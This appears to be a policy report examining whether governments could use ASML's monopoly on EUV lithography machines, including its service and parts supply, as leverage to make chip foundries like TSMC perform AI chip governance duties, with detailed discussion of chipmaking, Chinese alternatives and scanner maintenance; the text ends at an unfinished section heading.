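# ASML's EUV monopoly as leverage over chip foundries

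## How AI chips are made, and the argument for governing foundries through ASML

ASML is a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Philips and ASM International founded it as a joint venture in 1984. In 2025 it had about 44,000 employees and €32.7 billion in revenue. It is the only company that sells lithography machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chipmakers use them to print the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI models.

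The Dutch and US governments already use this monopoly to keep EUV machines out of China. In principle, a government could also use it to put pressure on companies that own the machines and rely on ASML to keep them running. The most important of these is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A government could let TSMC keep receiving new machines, spare parts and repairs only if TSMC helped control who gets AI chips or built certain safeguards into them. Whether TSMC would have to comply, and whether its compliance would make the chips easier to govern, depends on engineering, law, bargaining and which companies do what when a chip is made.

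### One chip, from design files to data centre

Nvidia, for example, designs AI processors and has another company make them. It dominates its market; *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts the leading firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86 percent. Nvidia's engineers describe the circuit in specialised design software, then send out a set of files giving the geometry of every layer.

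The files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For AI processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, though Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. It also says that most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three factories ("fabs") could run.

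Each layer of the design then gets its own photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. Two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, make most of the blank plates for EUV. The foundry or a specialist mask shop writes the pattern onto the blank with an electron beam, etches it, inspects the finished mask and repairs any defects.

The foundry then coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine called a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the film repeatedly until copies of the chip cover the wafer. Other machines develop the film and etch away or add material, and the wafer returns for its next layer, dozens of times. The full sequence can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The same work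 notes that one class of machine is useless to a chipmaker if another essential class is missing. ASML is therefore one of the suppliers whose absence would stop a fab, and the only one without a competitor.

Testing and packaging follow printing. Test equipment finds the working chips on the wafer, a saw cuts them apart, and a packaging line joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three firms make that memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC dominates the packaging too, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says there is no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The packaged chips are tested again and assembled into servers, which the buyers, mostly large cloud companies, install in data centres.

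It is Nvidia that sells the finished product. TSMC's customer is Nvidia, and TSMC has no contract with whoever ends up running the chip.

### What an EUV scanner does

ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography system as essentially a projector: light passes by way of the mask, optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer, and the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers use a rule called the Rayleigh criterion:

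smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor that depends on the process. A good scanner of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) type works at 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35 and a k of about 0.27, which gives features of roughly 38 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner works at 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33 and a k of about 0.32, which gives features of roughly 13 nanometres. EUV features are a third of the size, even though the optics gather a much narrower cone of light, because the wavelength is about fourteen times shorter.

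That short wavelength makes the machine very hard to build. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV scanner uses lenses. The mask is also a mirror. The light comes from droplets of tin that a laser turns into plasma, and after eleven reflections only about 2 percent of it reaches the wafer. One machine weighs nearly 200 tons and costs around $180 million. Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source.

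A DUV scanner can get below its 38-nanometre limit by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures, but this takes longer and causes more errors. Leading-edge foundries use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the rest, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* says that chipmakers will need the two in parallel. ASML's *Our products* calls the EUV technology "unique to ASML". No other company sells EUV machines, although China has reportedly built a prototype.

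### Chip governance duties and the ASML lever

A chip governance duty is an obligation meant to make AI chips traceable, limited or verifiable. Three examples, in the form they might take for a foundry:

- Before accepting an order, the foundry must establish who the customer is and turn away anyone on a prohibited list.
- The foundry must give every AI chip a unique identifier and report it to a registry. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
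- The foundry must refuse to make AI chips that lack some on-chip governance feature, such as location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. Since no signal outruns light, an answer within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates chip registries and software-based location checks as near-term engineering, and reports an estimate that a location network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Versions of these tools that resist serious tampering still need research.

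These duties could fall on actors other than foundries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets out similar duties for states, including unique identifiers and required design features. Foundries attract attention because there are few of them and every advanced AI chip is made in one.

From here on, "the ASML lever" means a government making ASML's supply of machines, service, parts or upgrades to a foundry depend on how that foundry behaves. People often confuse this with what governments do with ASML today.

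Barring EUV sales to China is a policy of denial. It aims to keep the machines from Chinese chipmakers, and it works as long as the machines don't arrive, whether or not China agrees to anything. Threatening to withdraw ASML's engineers and parts unless TSMC refuses certain designs is a policy of compulsion. The government wants TSMC to keep its machines and continue printing chips under new rules, so the policy depends on TSMC's compliance, and if the government ever has to carry out the threat, the policy has already gone wrong. A long record of successful denial is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that compulsion would work.

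### How work on AI compute treats lithography

Lithography features prominently in research on governing AI through its hardware, nearly always as a means of denying access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make computing power governable: it is detectable, measurable, excludable (whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them), and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. The paper discusses ASML's monopoly under the last property, as part of the reason the other three hold. The enforcement mechanisms it describes act on chips and their users, for instance by limiting the connections between chips or switching chips off remotely.

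Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms by function. Two of the seven enforcement mechanisms involve lithography, and both work by withholding machines. One is export control, and the other is control over chipmaking equipment in general. Ansari calls the second "the most upstream enforcement point" and compares it to the way non-proliferation regimes restrict enrichment technology.

The treaty proposals show the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs, and only two include export controls on fab equipment. One of those two, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would by default deny AI chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and even members would need the consensus of an executive council to get it. The stated reason is that AI chips typically last a few years, while the capacity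 to make them can last many more. *The Closing Window* (2026) would let equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to accept a future verification regime.

These last two proposals attach conditions to supply rather than simply denying it, and Scher and colleagues count the right to make chips as an incentive to join. But the conditions apply to states, and they have the most force before a machine is delivered. They have less force on a foundry that already has working scanners.

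The duties themselves also appear in this literature. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want inspectors to check that fabs are putting agreed features on their chips and are not producing chips without authorisation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists equipment control and fab inspection next to each other, but as separate interventions. The idea of using equipment control to pressure fabs into accepting inspection is mostly missing from this literature.

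One paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), does in effect propose using ASML as leverage. It proposes a chain of custody for AI chips, which governments could enforce across borders by cutting off violators' access to ASML's machines or chip design software, or by "denying upstream support from vendors". It calls this "soft enforcement through ecosystem leverage" and describes it as most useful where legal authority is fragmented. The passage on this leverage is only a few sentences long and leaves open which government would give ASML the order, under what law, and why the violator would believe the threat.

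### The argument in six premises

Filling those gaps takes a longer argument. Its conclusion is that a government can use ASML's supply to make a leading-edge foundry accept and keep performing a chip governance duty, and that this achieves something worthwhile in governing AI chips. The conclusion depends on all six premises below, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, even a perfect monopoly is no help if no government has the legal power to use it.

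1. Leading-edge foundries need EUV machines and can get them only from ASML. A foundry that could print competitive AI chips with DUV alone, or buy from a rival, could ignore the threat.
2. Foundries still need ASML after they have bought a machine. TSMC already owns a large share of the installed base, meaning the machines ASML has sold that are still in use. If those could run for years without ASML's engineers, parts and software, the lever would reach TSMC's plans for expansion but not its present output.
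3. Some government can lawfully make ASML's supply conditional on a foundry's conduct. An order not to ship a machine to a given country is familiar. An order not to repair a machine in Taiwan because of how its owner treats customers is much less so, and the Netherlands, the United States and Taiwan would all have an interest in it.
4. The foundry would believe the threat. Stopping TSMC's machines would also hurt Nvidia, its customers and quite possibly the government making the threat, and a foundry that expects the government to back down has little reason to comply.
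5. The foundry can perform the duty, and performing it settles something about the finished chip. A foundry works from someone else's design and hands the result back. There may be duties it could carry out to the letter while the chips remained as hard to trace or limit as before.
6. Someone can detect a breach. Without that, the foundry can promise and carry on as usual, and the government cannot tell when to act on its threat or when to drop it.

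Keeping EUV machines out of China requires much less. The first premise must hold, and a government needs an ordinary export ban and some way to catch smuggling of the 200-ton machines.

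## Whether foundries can do without ASML's EUV machines

No other company sells EUV machines yet, so a foundry that wanted to escape ASML's leverage today would have to print its chips without EUV. This works up to a point, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has spent several years testing how far it can go.

### Why ASML has no rival

ASML's monopoly owes much to the time EUV took to develop. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the company then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros to reach the first commercial chips in 2019. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that also make DUV scanners, dropped out of EUV during that time. In 2012 the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and committed more than a billion euros to its research.

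A newcomer would first need a light source. In ASML's machines, a laser made by the German company Trumpf hits tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that reaches about 200,000 degrees Celsius and emits EUV light. ASML's Cymer business builds the rest of the source in San Diego. Making some EUV light this way is easier than building a source a fab can use. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese source would be meaningful progress if it were powerful and reliable and didn't produce too much contamination. Tin debris settles on the mirror that collects the light, and a fab needs the source to run day and night.

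A newcomer's mirrors would also have to be nearly as good as Zeiss's, because small differences in reflectivity compound from one mirror to the next. Ordinary surfaces absorb EUV light, so Zeiss coats each mirror with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even these mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent remains after eleven reflections (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). If a newcomer's mirrors reflected 60 percent, 0.4 percent would remain, and every exposure would take about five times as long unless the source were five times as strong.

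A newcomer couldn't buy its mirrors from Zeiss. Export controls keep the EUV optics out of China, and ASML owns 24.9 percent of Zeiss's semiconductor business (Kwon 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*). Besides the light source and optics, the machine needs vacuum systems, measuring equipment, control software and wafer stages that move with nanometre accuracy. ASML gets thousands of these components from a supplier network that grew up around it. It also has years of data on what breaks and why, which a newcomer could collect only once its own machines were running in customers' fabs.

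### Printing fine features with DUV

Chip engineers usually talk about pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, which covers both the line and the gap. A DUV scanner that can print 38-nanometre features can manage a pitch of about 76 nanometres in one exposure. TSMC's 5-nanometre process has lines at a pitch of 28, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. (Names like "5-nanometre" are labels for a generation and don't measure anything on the chip.)

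The simplest way to close that gap is to split a layer's pattern between two masks. The foundry prints and etches half the lines, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the other half between the first. The second set must be within a few nanometres of its intended position, or the lines touch.

Self-aligned patterning avoids some of that risk. It goes like this:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch it can manage, and an etching machine turns them into ridges.
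2. Another machine covers the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. A second etch strips the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each ridge.
4. A third etch removes the ridges. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, so there are now twice as many lines at half the pitch.
5. The foundry uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below, and goes back to the scanner to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

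Repeating steps 2 to 4, with the walls as the new ridges, halves the pitch again. This is called quadruple patterning, and according to SemiAnalysis it is generally as far as chipmakers can stretch DUV economically.

Each repetition adds steps that can go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* lists the drawbacks as more wafers used, more points of failure, and more demanding etching and measuring equipment. According to TechPowerUp, Intel relied on quadruple patterning for its first 10-nanometre processes, partly to depend less on EUV, and ran into a series of delays.

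SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, disagrees with the usual account of costs. It argues that splitting a layer between two DUV exposures is much cheaper than one EUV exposure and uses half the energy, and that even four DUV exposures cost less than two with EUV. If that is right, EUV's advantage lies less in the cost of printing any one layer than in avoiding the errors and delays that build up over a whole chip with DUV. A buyer willing to wait, or to throw away a lot of chips, can then get further with DUV than is usually assumed.

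### AI chips without EUV

Foundries once made the world's best AI chips with DUV machines alone. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process didn't use EUV, and it produced Nvidia's A100, which launched in 2020 and was widely used to train large models. SMIC later developed its own 7-nanometre-class process, N+2, which it has used for Huawei's Ascend 910 series of AI processors. The Ascend 910C puts two large pieces of silicon in one package.

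The best public evidence on N+3, SMIC's newest process, comes from Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut the chip open and measured it under an electron microscope. They found quadruple patterning in the transistor fins, where it turned ridges 128 nanometres apart into fins 32 nanometres apart, and in the lowest layer of wiring, which has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. That is tighter than the 36-nanometre pitch in the chips Intel now ships on 18A, its most advanced process. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an older process that, unlike N+3, uses some EUV.

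Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading too much into the wiring figure. N6 gets its density without quadruple patterning in the layers they compared, and N+3 is still 38 percent less dense than the densest version of 18A. The chip also uses a lot of power. Apple's low-power cores deliver 20 percent more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core and draw 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs, so it doesn't measure SMIC's process alone.

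AI processors are harder to make than phone chips because they are so much bigger. A simple model of yield, the share of chips that work, is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

The Kirin phone chip measures about 140 square millimetres and a large AI processor about 800. If, for illustration, 70 percent of the phone chips worked, about 13 percent of the AI processors would work at the same defect density. Designers reduce the loss by building in spare cores and switching off faulty ones, but larger chips still have lower yields. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for this reason and concludes that N+3 won't be a viable way to make data-centre AI chips, though China may continue for reasons of national pride.

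"Viable" there means commercially viable. Ahmad and Wagner put more weight on the possibility that Chinese chips become good enough to run AI models and do security-sensitive work, which wouldn't require matching TSMC. They also report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on the government's orders.

Ahmad and Wagner sketch a next DUV process, N+4, that would match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation. They find each step plausible, but because the difficulties add up, they expect it to take longer and cost more than the previous process. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that experts also doubt that going beyond the 5-nanometre class would be worth the cost. Huawei hopes to make up the difference in density by stacking layers of logic, and projects 295 million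 transistors per square millimetre by 2031. By the same count, Ahmad and Wagner put AMD's MI450X AI chip at about 460 million in 2026.

SMIC still depends on ASML even without EUV, because it has done its multi-patterning on ASML's DUV scanners. China is also developing its own DUV machines. SMIC has been testing one from a Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng, for 7-nanometre-class chips, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by TrendForce. In July 2026, HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* described a state-funded DUV project as having moved beyond prototypes. However, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a finding that the flagship Chinese DUV machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

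### The alternatives in late 2026

The most advanced known attempt at a rival EUV machine is in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by then. Köhler (2026) gave the same account that September in *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?*

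The government aims to have working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The project's main problem is the optics, because it has no supplier equal to Zeiss. The team has salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them. *La guerre des semi-conducteurs passe par ASML* (24matins, 2026) reports that US officials also suspect that a key ASML machine has ended up in China, which ASML denies. Salvage can supply enough parts for a prototype but not for a production line, which needs many copies of the same part and replacements when they wear out.

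Even after a first working chip, China would still be far from a machine that prints wafers quickly, with layers that line up and few enough defects for a foundry to make money. Kwon reports an interview in which Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a "reasonable estimate" for China to develop its own EUV machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has put China ten to fifteen years behind. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, though ASML itself took 18 years to get from prototype to product. China should be faster, since its engineers know EUV lithography works and have ASML's machines to copy, but going from first light to volume production in five years would be remarkable.

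Three other technologies often come up as ways round ASML, and they would affect the lever differently.

Substrate, an American start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had used X-rays from a particle accelerator to print features comparable to those from ASML's best machines. Printing fine lines on test wafers demonstrates resolution, but manufacturing processors also requires speed, alignment and yield. Substrate has said it wants to run its own fabs rather than sell its machines. If it succeeds, it would be a new foundry that doesn't depend on ASML's EUV machines, but TSMC would still have only ASML to buy from.

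xLight is also American and also uses a particle accelerator, but it is developing only a light source. Its laser would feed EUV light into ASML's scanners in place of the exploding tin. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to put up to $150 million into the company. Even if the source works perfectly, a foundry that wants to use it will need an ASML scanner to plug it into.

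Canon's nanoimprint machines press a patterned template into a soft film on the wafer, like a stamp, so they need no projection optics. Canon has sold them since 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. It says they can form lines 14 nanometres wide. But a template that touches the wafer can damage it or pick up dirt, and a processor has dozens of layers that must line up. Memory makers have shown more interest, because a memory chip can tolerate some faulty cells. No foundry has announced volume production of advanced AI processors with nanoimprint.

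### Whether using the lever wears it out

Even a secure monopoly might not last if it is used to threaten customers. A customer that fears losing its supply has a reason to pay for a worse machine as a backup. That gives the worse machine's maker money and a fab in which to find and fix the machine's faults. In time the machine gets good enough that the threat of losing ASML's supply no longer works on the customer.

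ASML makes this argument about China. In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that passing the MATCH Act, a US bill to further restrict equipment sales to China, would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. His remarks were reported by Reuters and relayed by the state-run *Global Times* in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Rohmund said much the same in an interview in September. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, so it would have reason to oppose the bill even if the argument were false.

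The usual reply is that China would have tried to develop its own lithography machines anyway. Its national chip fund dates from 2014, four years before Washington began pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales, and Rohmund himself says that Chinese researchers have worked on lithography for decades. The restrictions therefore didn't create the ambition, but they may have changed how hard China pursued it. The dates fit that reading about as well, since the recruitment drive that brought ASML's former engineers to Shenzhen began in 2019, a year after the American pressure started.

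Huawei is the most telling case. Until late 2020 it was one of TSMC's largest customers and, by Ahmad and Wagner's account, the only one on TSMC's first EUV process. While it could buy those chips, it had little reason to get involved in lithography. After the United States cut it off, Huawei started funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC's fabs, and it now coordinates much of the EUV project. This looks like the behaviour ASML warns about.

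The same restrictions also served their purpose. Reuters' sources said they had slowed China's progress for years and held back Huawei's production of advanced chips. ASML's warning does not seem very alarming given the company's own timeline. If China is 15 years from a competitive EUV machine and further pressure cut that in half, ASML would still have the market to itself until about 2034.

### TSMC, Samsung and Intel have other options

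China's experience only partly applies to the leading foundries. Chinese fabs can't buy EUV machines, so even a poor domestic one will have a guaranteed market and a government to cover the losses. TSMC can buy the best machine available, so any rival supplier it funded would have to compete with ASML's current product for every order, and would probably lose for at least a decade.

Reporting chip identifiers to a registry would cost a foundry very little compared with the billions that ASML's technology took to develop, so a foundry facing only that demand would have no good reason to build a replacement. It might start to if it expected each demand to lead to a bigger one, or if it saw another foundry lose its supply from ASML. How much the government's leverage weakens therefore probably depends more on how predictable the government is than on whether it makes a threat at all.

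DUV is a poor substitute for EUV at these companies. TSMC can make 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV, but its customers are paying for chips several generations newer. It would also need many more DUV exposures for each wafer, and therefore more DUV scanners, which come mainly from ASML, though Nikon sells some. If TSMC lost its EUV supply but Samsung and Intel kept theirs, Nvidia could take its newest designs to them, as far as their capacity allowed. If all three foundries lost it together, their customers would have nowhere better to go, and a return to DUV would hurt each foundry less than it would hurt the world's supply of AI chips.

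TSMC, Samsung and Intel are in different positions. Samsung uses EUV for both memory and processors, so a cut-off would hurt both businesses, though memory is also where nanoimprint has the best prospects. Intel has had the US government as a major shareholder since 2025, which gives it a powerful ally against foreign threats and perhaps a route to American alternatives. All three could jointly fund new lithography, as they did in 2012, but this time at a company other than ASML. They could also order earlier and keep more parts in stock, which would give them some protection within months without depending on a start-up's success.

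For these foundries, the first premise looks sound into the early 2030s and quite possibly well beyond. It is much weaker for a buyer like the Chinese state, which will accept AI chips that are older, use more power and cost more.

A longer-term harm remains, more to AI governance than to ASML. *The Closing Window*, which asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, treats concentration in the chip supply chain as worth preserving for its own sake. It argues that tracking new chips is feasible when there are few fabs and few equipment makers, and that keeping it feasible is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. It classes losing the ability to track new chips as difficult to reverse.

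Tracking is easier with only one supplier of EUV machines, even if nobody ever threatens a foundry. A threat that drove even one large chipmaker to back a second supplier would put that advantage at risk, since the new supplier could sell to fabs that no government was watching. Most of the harm would come ten or fifteen years later, when the officials who made the threat would probably have left office.

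## What a foundry needs from ASML after buying a machine

A foundry that loses ASML's support still has its scanners, but they could stop at once or break down one by one as parts wear out. The foundry would also miss upgrades, which would slow its growth without reducing its current output. For EUV machines, the evidence points mainly to breakdowns spread over months, and the parts most likely to cause them are in the light source.

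### The machines already in fabs

*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) counts 190 EUV scanners of the types used for volume production that ASML had shipped by March 2023. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists another 44 EUV systems sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The company expects to ship about 65 in 2026, which would bring the total to nearly 350, not counting those shipped in the last nine months of 2023.

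ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading customers' machines in 2025, a quarter of its sales. This business brought in €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and €2.8 billion in the second, according to ASML (2026). ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives €3.3 billion for the third quarter and a forecast of €3.7 billion for the fourth, which would bring the year to about €12 billion.

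These figures are a poor measure of how much foundries need ASML to keep their machines running. They cover DUV as well as EUV, and they combine repairs with upgrades that customers buy to get more output. ASML's Roger Dassen said upgrades were the main reason the third quarter beat the company's forecast.

About 95 percent of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s. But keeping the PAS 5500 running takes a lot of work. Suppliers have stopped making some of its electronics, and engineers who knew the machine have retired, so ASML has had to redesign circuit boards, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A foundry trying to maintain a much more complicated EUV scanner without ASML would face the same problems and start with less documentation.

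### Parts that wear out

Many of the parts that need regular attention are in the light source. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) explains how the source works and what goes wrong with it.

The droplet generator melts tin in a heated vessel, and gas pressure pushes the liquid through a filter and out of a tiny nozzle. Vibrations break the jet into droplets about 27 micrometres across, which fly through the vacuum at about 80 metres per second. The laser hits each droplet twice, first to spread it out and then to turn it into plasma. If the generator fails, the scanner has no light and can't print anything.

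The NXE:3400C, which ASML began shipping around 2019, made the droplet generator less of a burden because operators can add tin while the machine runs. Tin is easy to buy, so a foundry could probably keep the machine supplied without ASML. Replacing the generator would be much harder, because the foundry would need one that places droplets to within about a micrometre.

The collector, the mirror that gathers the light, is exposed to tin debris. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the tin and carries much of it away. Some of the hydrogen also reacts with tin to form a gas that pumps can remove. The mirror still gets dirtier. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's summary of a 2021 ASML conference talk, reports that collectors lost 10 percent of their performance after 200 billion laser pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 46 days of continuous running.

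If the loss continued at the same rate and nobody cleaned or replaced the mirror, about half the light would be left after ten months, and exposures would take twice as long. The scanner's output would fall sharply, though by less than half, because it also spends time moving and aligning wafers. Maas and colleagues note that ASML's speed figures for its NXE:3800E assume a clean collector.

Engineers can swap a collector mirror on the NXE:3400C in under eight hours, but a foundry cut off from ASML would have difficulty finding a good replacement. It could clean some of its old mirrors, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* says that the modular design of the source chamber allows for this. Cleaning removes tin but does not repair a damaged coating.

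Collectors could also wear out faster as light sources become more powerful. Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* describes a test in which ASML raised the droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second. At the higher rate, 200 billion pulses take 23 days, so future collectors will have to survive more pulses to last as long as today's.

The third critical part of the source is the drive laser, a carbon dioxide laser with a chain of amplifiers. Without a working laser, the scanner stops, just as it does without tin. Trumpf makes the laser, so ASML isn't the only company that knows how to repair it. But to deal with Trumpf directly, a foundry would need Trumpf's agreement, and perhaps the German government's too. In EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), Jens Brunne of Trumpf says that more powerful lasers helped raise the output of EUV sources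 from 250 to 600 watts. He also describes a new laser design that will be simpler to service.

ASML's customers normally send worn parts back. The company reuses 90 percent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, and it is doing more repairs close to customers' fabs. A foundry's stock of spares may therefore protect it less than it seems to. If ASML closed its repair centres to the foundry, the foundry could use each spare only once unless it learned to repair the part itself.

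EUV scanners need a lot of attention even with ASML's full support. Their reliability is usually measured by availability, the share of time a machine is ready for production. Farrar reported availability of up to 70 percent for an early generation of 20-watt sources, mostly because collectors lasted longer. By 2019, according to Fomenkov, sources at customers' fabs were available more than 85 percent of the time. *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (2021) attributes further improvement to a modular source chamber and an automatic tin supply. Chen's summary puts the availability of whole machines in mid-2021 at 75 to 95 percent, which means 1.5 to 7.5 days out of production in a 30-day month. These figures are several years old, and current machines are probably more reliable.

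### Maintenance, calibration and engineers

Foundries are better placed to take over routine maintenance than to make parts. ASML warns investors that customers may "perform more of these services themselves" or hire other companies, and the word "more" implies that customers already do some of the work. TSMC's engineers have run EUV machines in volume production for years, so they can recognize a failing machine and could handle many inspections, adjustments and part swaps without help if they had the tools, manuals and access codes.

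Harder faults go to specialists. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff for all its machines, and they provide support around the clock because chipmakers want their scanners running day and night. ASML says engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries. It expects to need more support staff as customers install more EUV machines, and warns that a shortage could affect how well the machines perform.

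A foundry might respond by hiring ASML's local engineers, since many of the people who service machines in Taiwan live there. This would probably help with diagnosis and repairs within weeks. But the engineers could do little about a missing droplet generator, and after leaving ASML they would lose access to its latest fault data and to its designers in the Netherlands and San Diego.

A foundry also needs to keep its scanner calibrated, because each layer has to line up with the one below to within about a nanometre. ASML's software uses measurements from earlier wafers to correct the next exposures, and the company says advanced chips would be impossible without it. The installed software would presumably keep working after support ended, unless its licence expired or it needed regular permission from ASML. The foundry would have more trouble when it replaced a major part and had to realign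 the machine, or when it hit a software fault that only ASML could fix.

ASML's efforts to cut downtime also make its customers somewhat less dependent on it, because a task that takes an ASML engineer less time is usually easier for a customer to learn. The source chamber it introduced in 2019 has separate doors for changing the collector and for other work, and engineers no longer have to adjust the laser beam by hand.

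A poorly calibrated scanner would still be useful. The foundry could use it for layers with looser requirements and save its best machines for the finest layers. At first, the lost precision would probably reduce the share of working chips and increase the time spent measuring and correcting wafers. It would take much longer for the machine to become unusable.

### Upgrades

Spending on upgrades is growing fastest, but losing them would hurt a foundry least in the short run. The NXE:3800E can print 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than the previous model's 160. Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute the increase to a better droplet generator, a stronger laser, a new collector design and better plasma control.

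ASML shipped some of these scanners before they could reach full speed and finished upgrading them in customers' fabs in 2025. A foundry that lost ASML's support before the upgrade would have been left with slower machines than it had ordered. Other upgrades go beyond what the foundry ordered, and it can keep working at its old speed without them.

Upgrades matter more now because foundries can't get enough new machines. ASML reports that its customers expect demand for chips to exceed what they can supply until at least 2028. An upgrade gives them more output from their existing scanners without more factory space. For a foundry with 100 scanners, upgrades that raised each one's output by 10 percent would add as much capacity as ten more machines. If ASML withheld upgrades from TSMC, TSMC would lose potential sales and Samsung or Intel would have a chance to catch up, but TSMC would still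 make every chip it was already making.

### The reported remote shutdown

ASML may be able to stop a machine much faster by disabling it remotely. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (21 May 2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. Two of these people said US officials had privately raised the risk of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely.

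The South China Morning Post's fuller version of the story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, adds that the shutdown applies to EUV machines and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TechCentral (2024) and other outlets published the same agency article, so their versions are not further evidence.

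The claim is plausible, since an EUV scanner depends on software and ASML already diagnoses faults from machine data. But the reported assurance does not explain how a shutdown would work. ASML might send a command over a network, which TSMC could try to block by disconnecting the machine. Or the scanner might need regular authorisation from ASML, in which case disconnecting it would only delay the shutdown. It also matters whether ASML could reverse the shutdown. Damaging the machine would suit an invasion, when the aim is to keep it from China, but would be useless for pressing TSMC to accept new rules and continue producing.

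If ASML remotely stopped even one scanner over a dispute about chip governance, TSMC and every other customer would have a strong reason to look for the mechanism and remove it. Their ordinary need for replacement parts is harder to escape, because scanner parts wear out.

### What happened in China after October 2022

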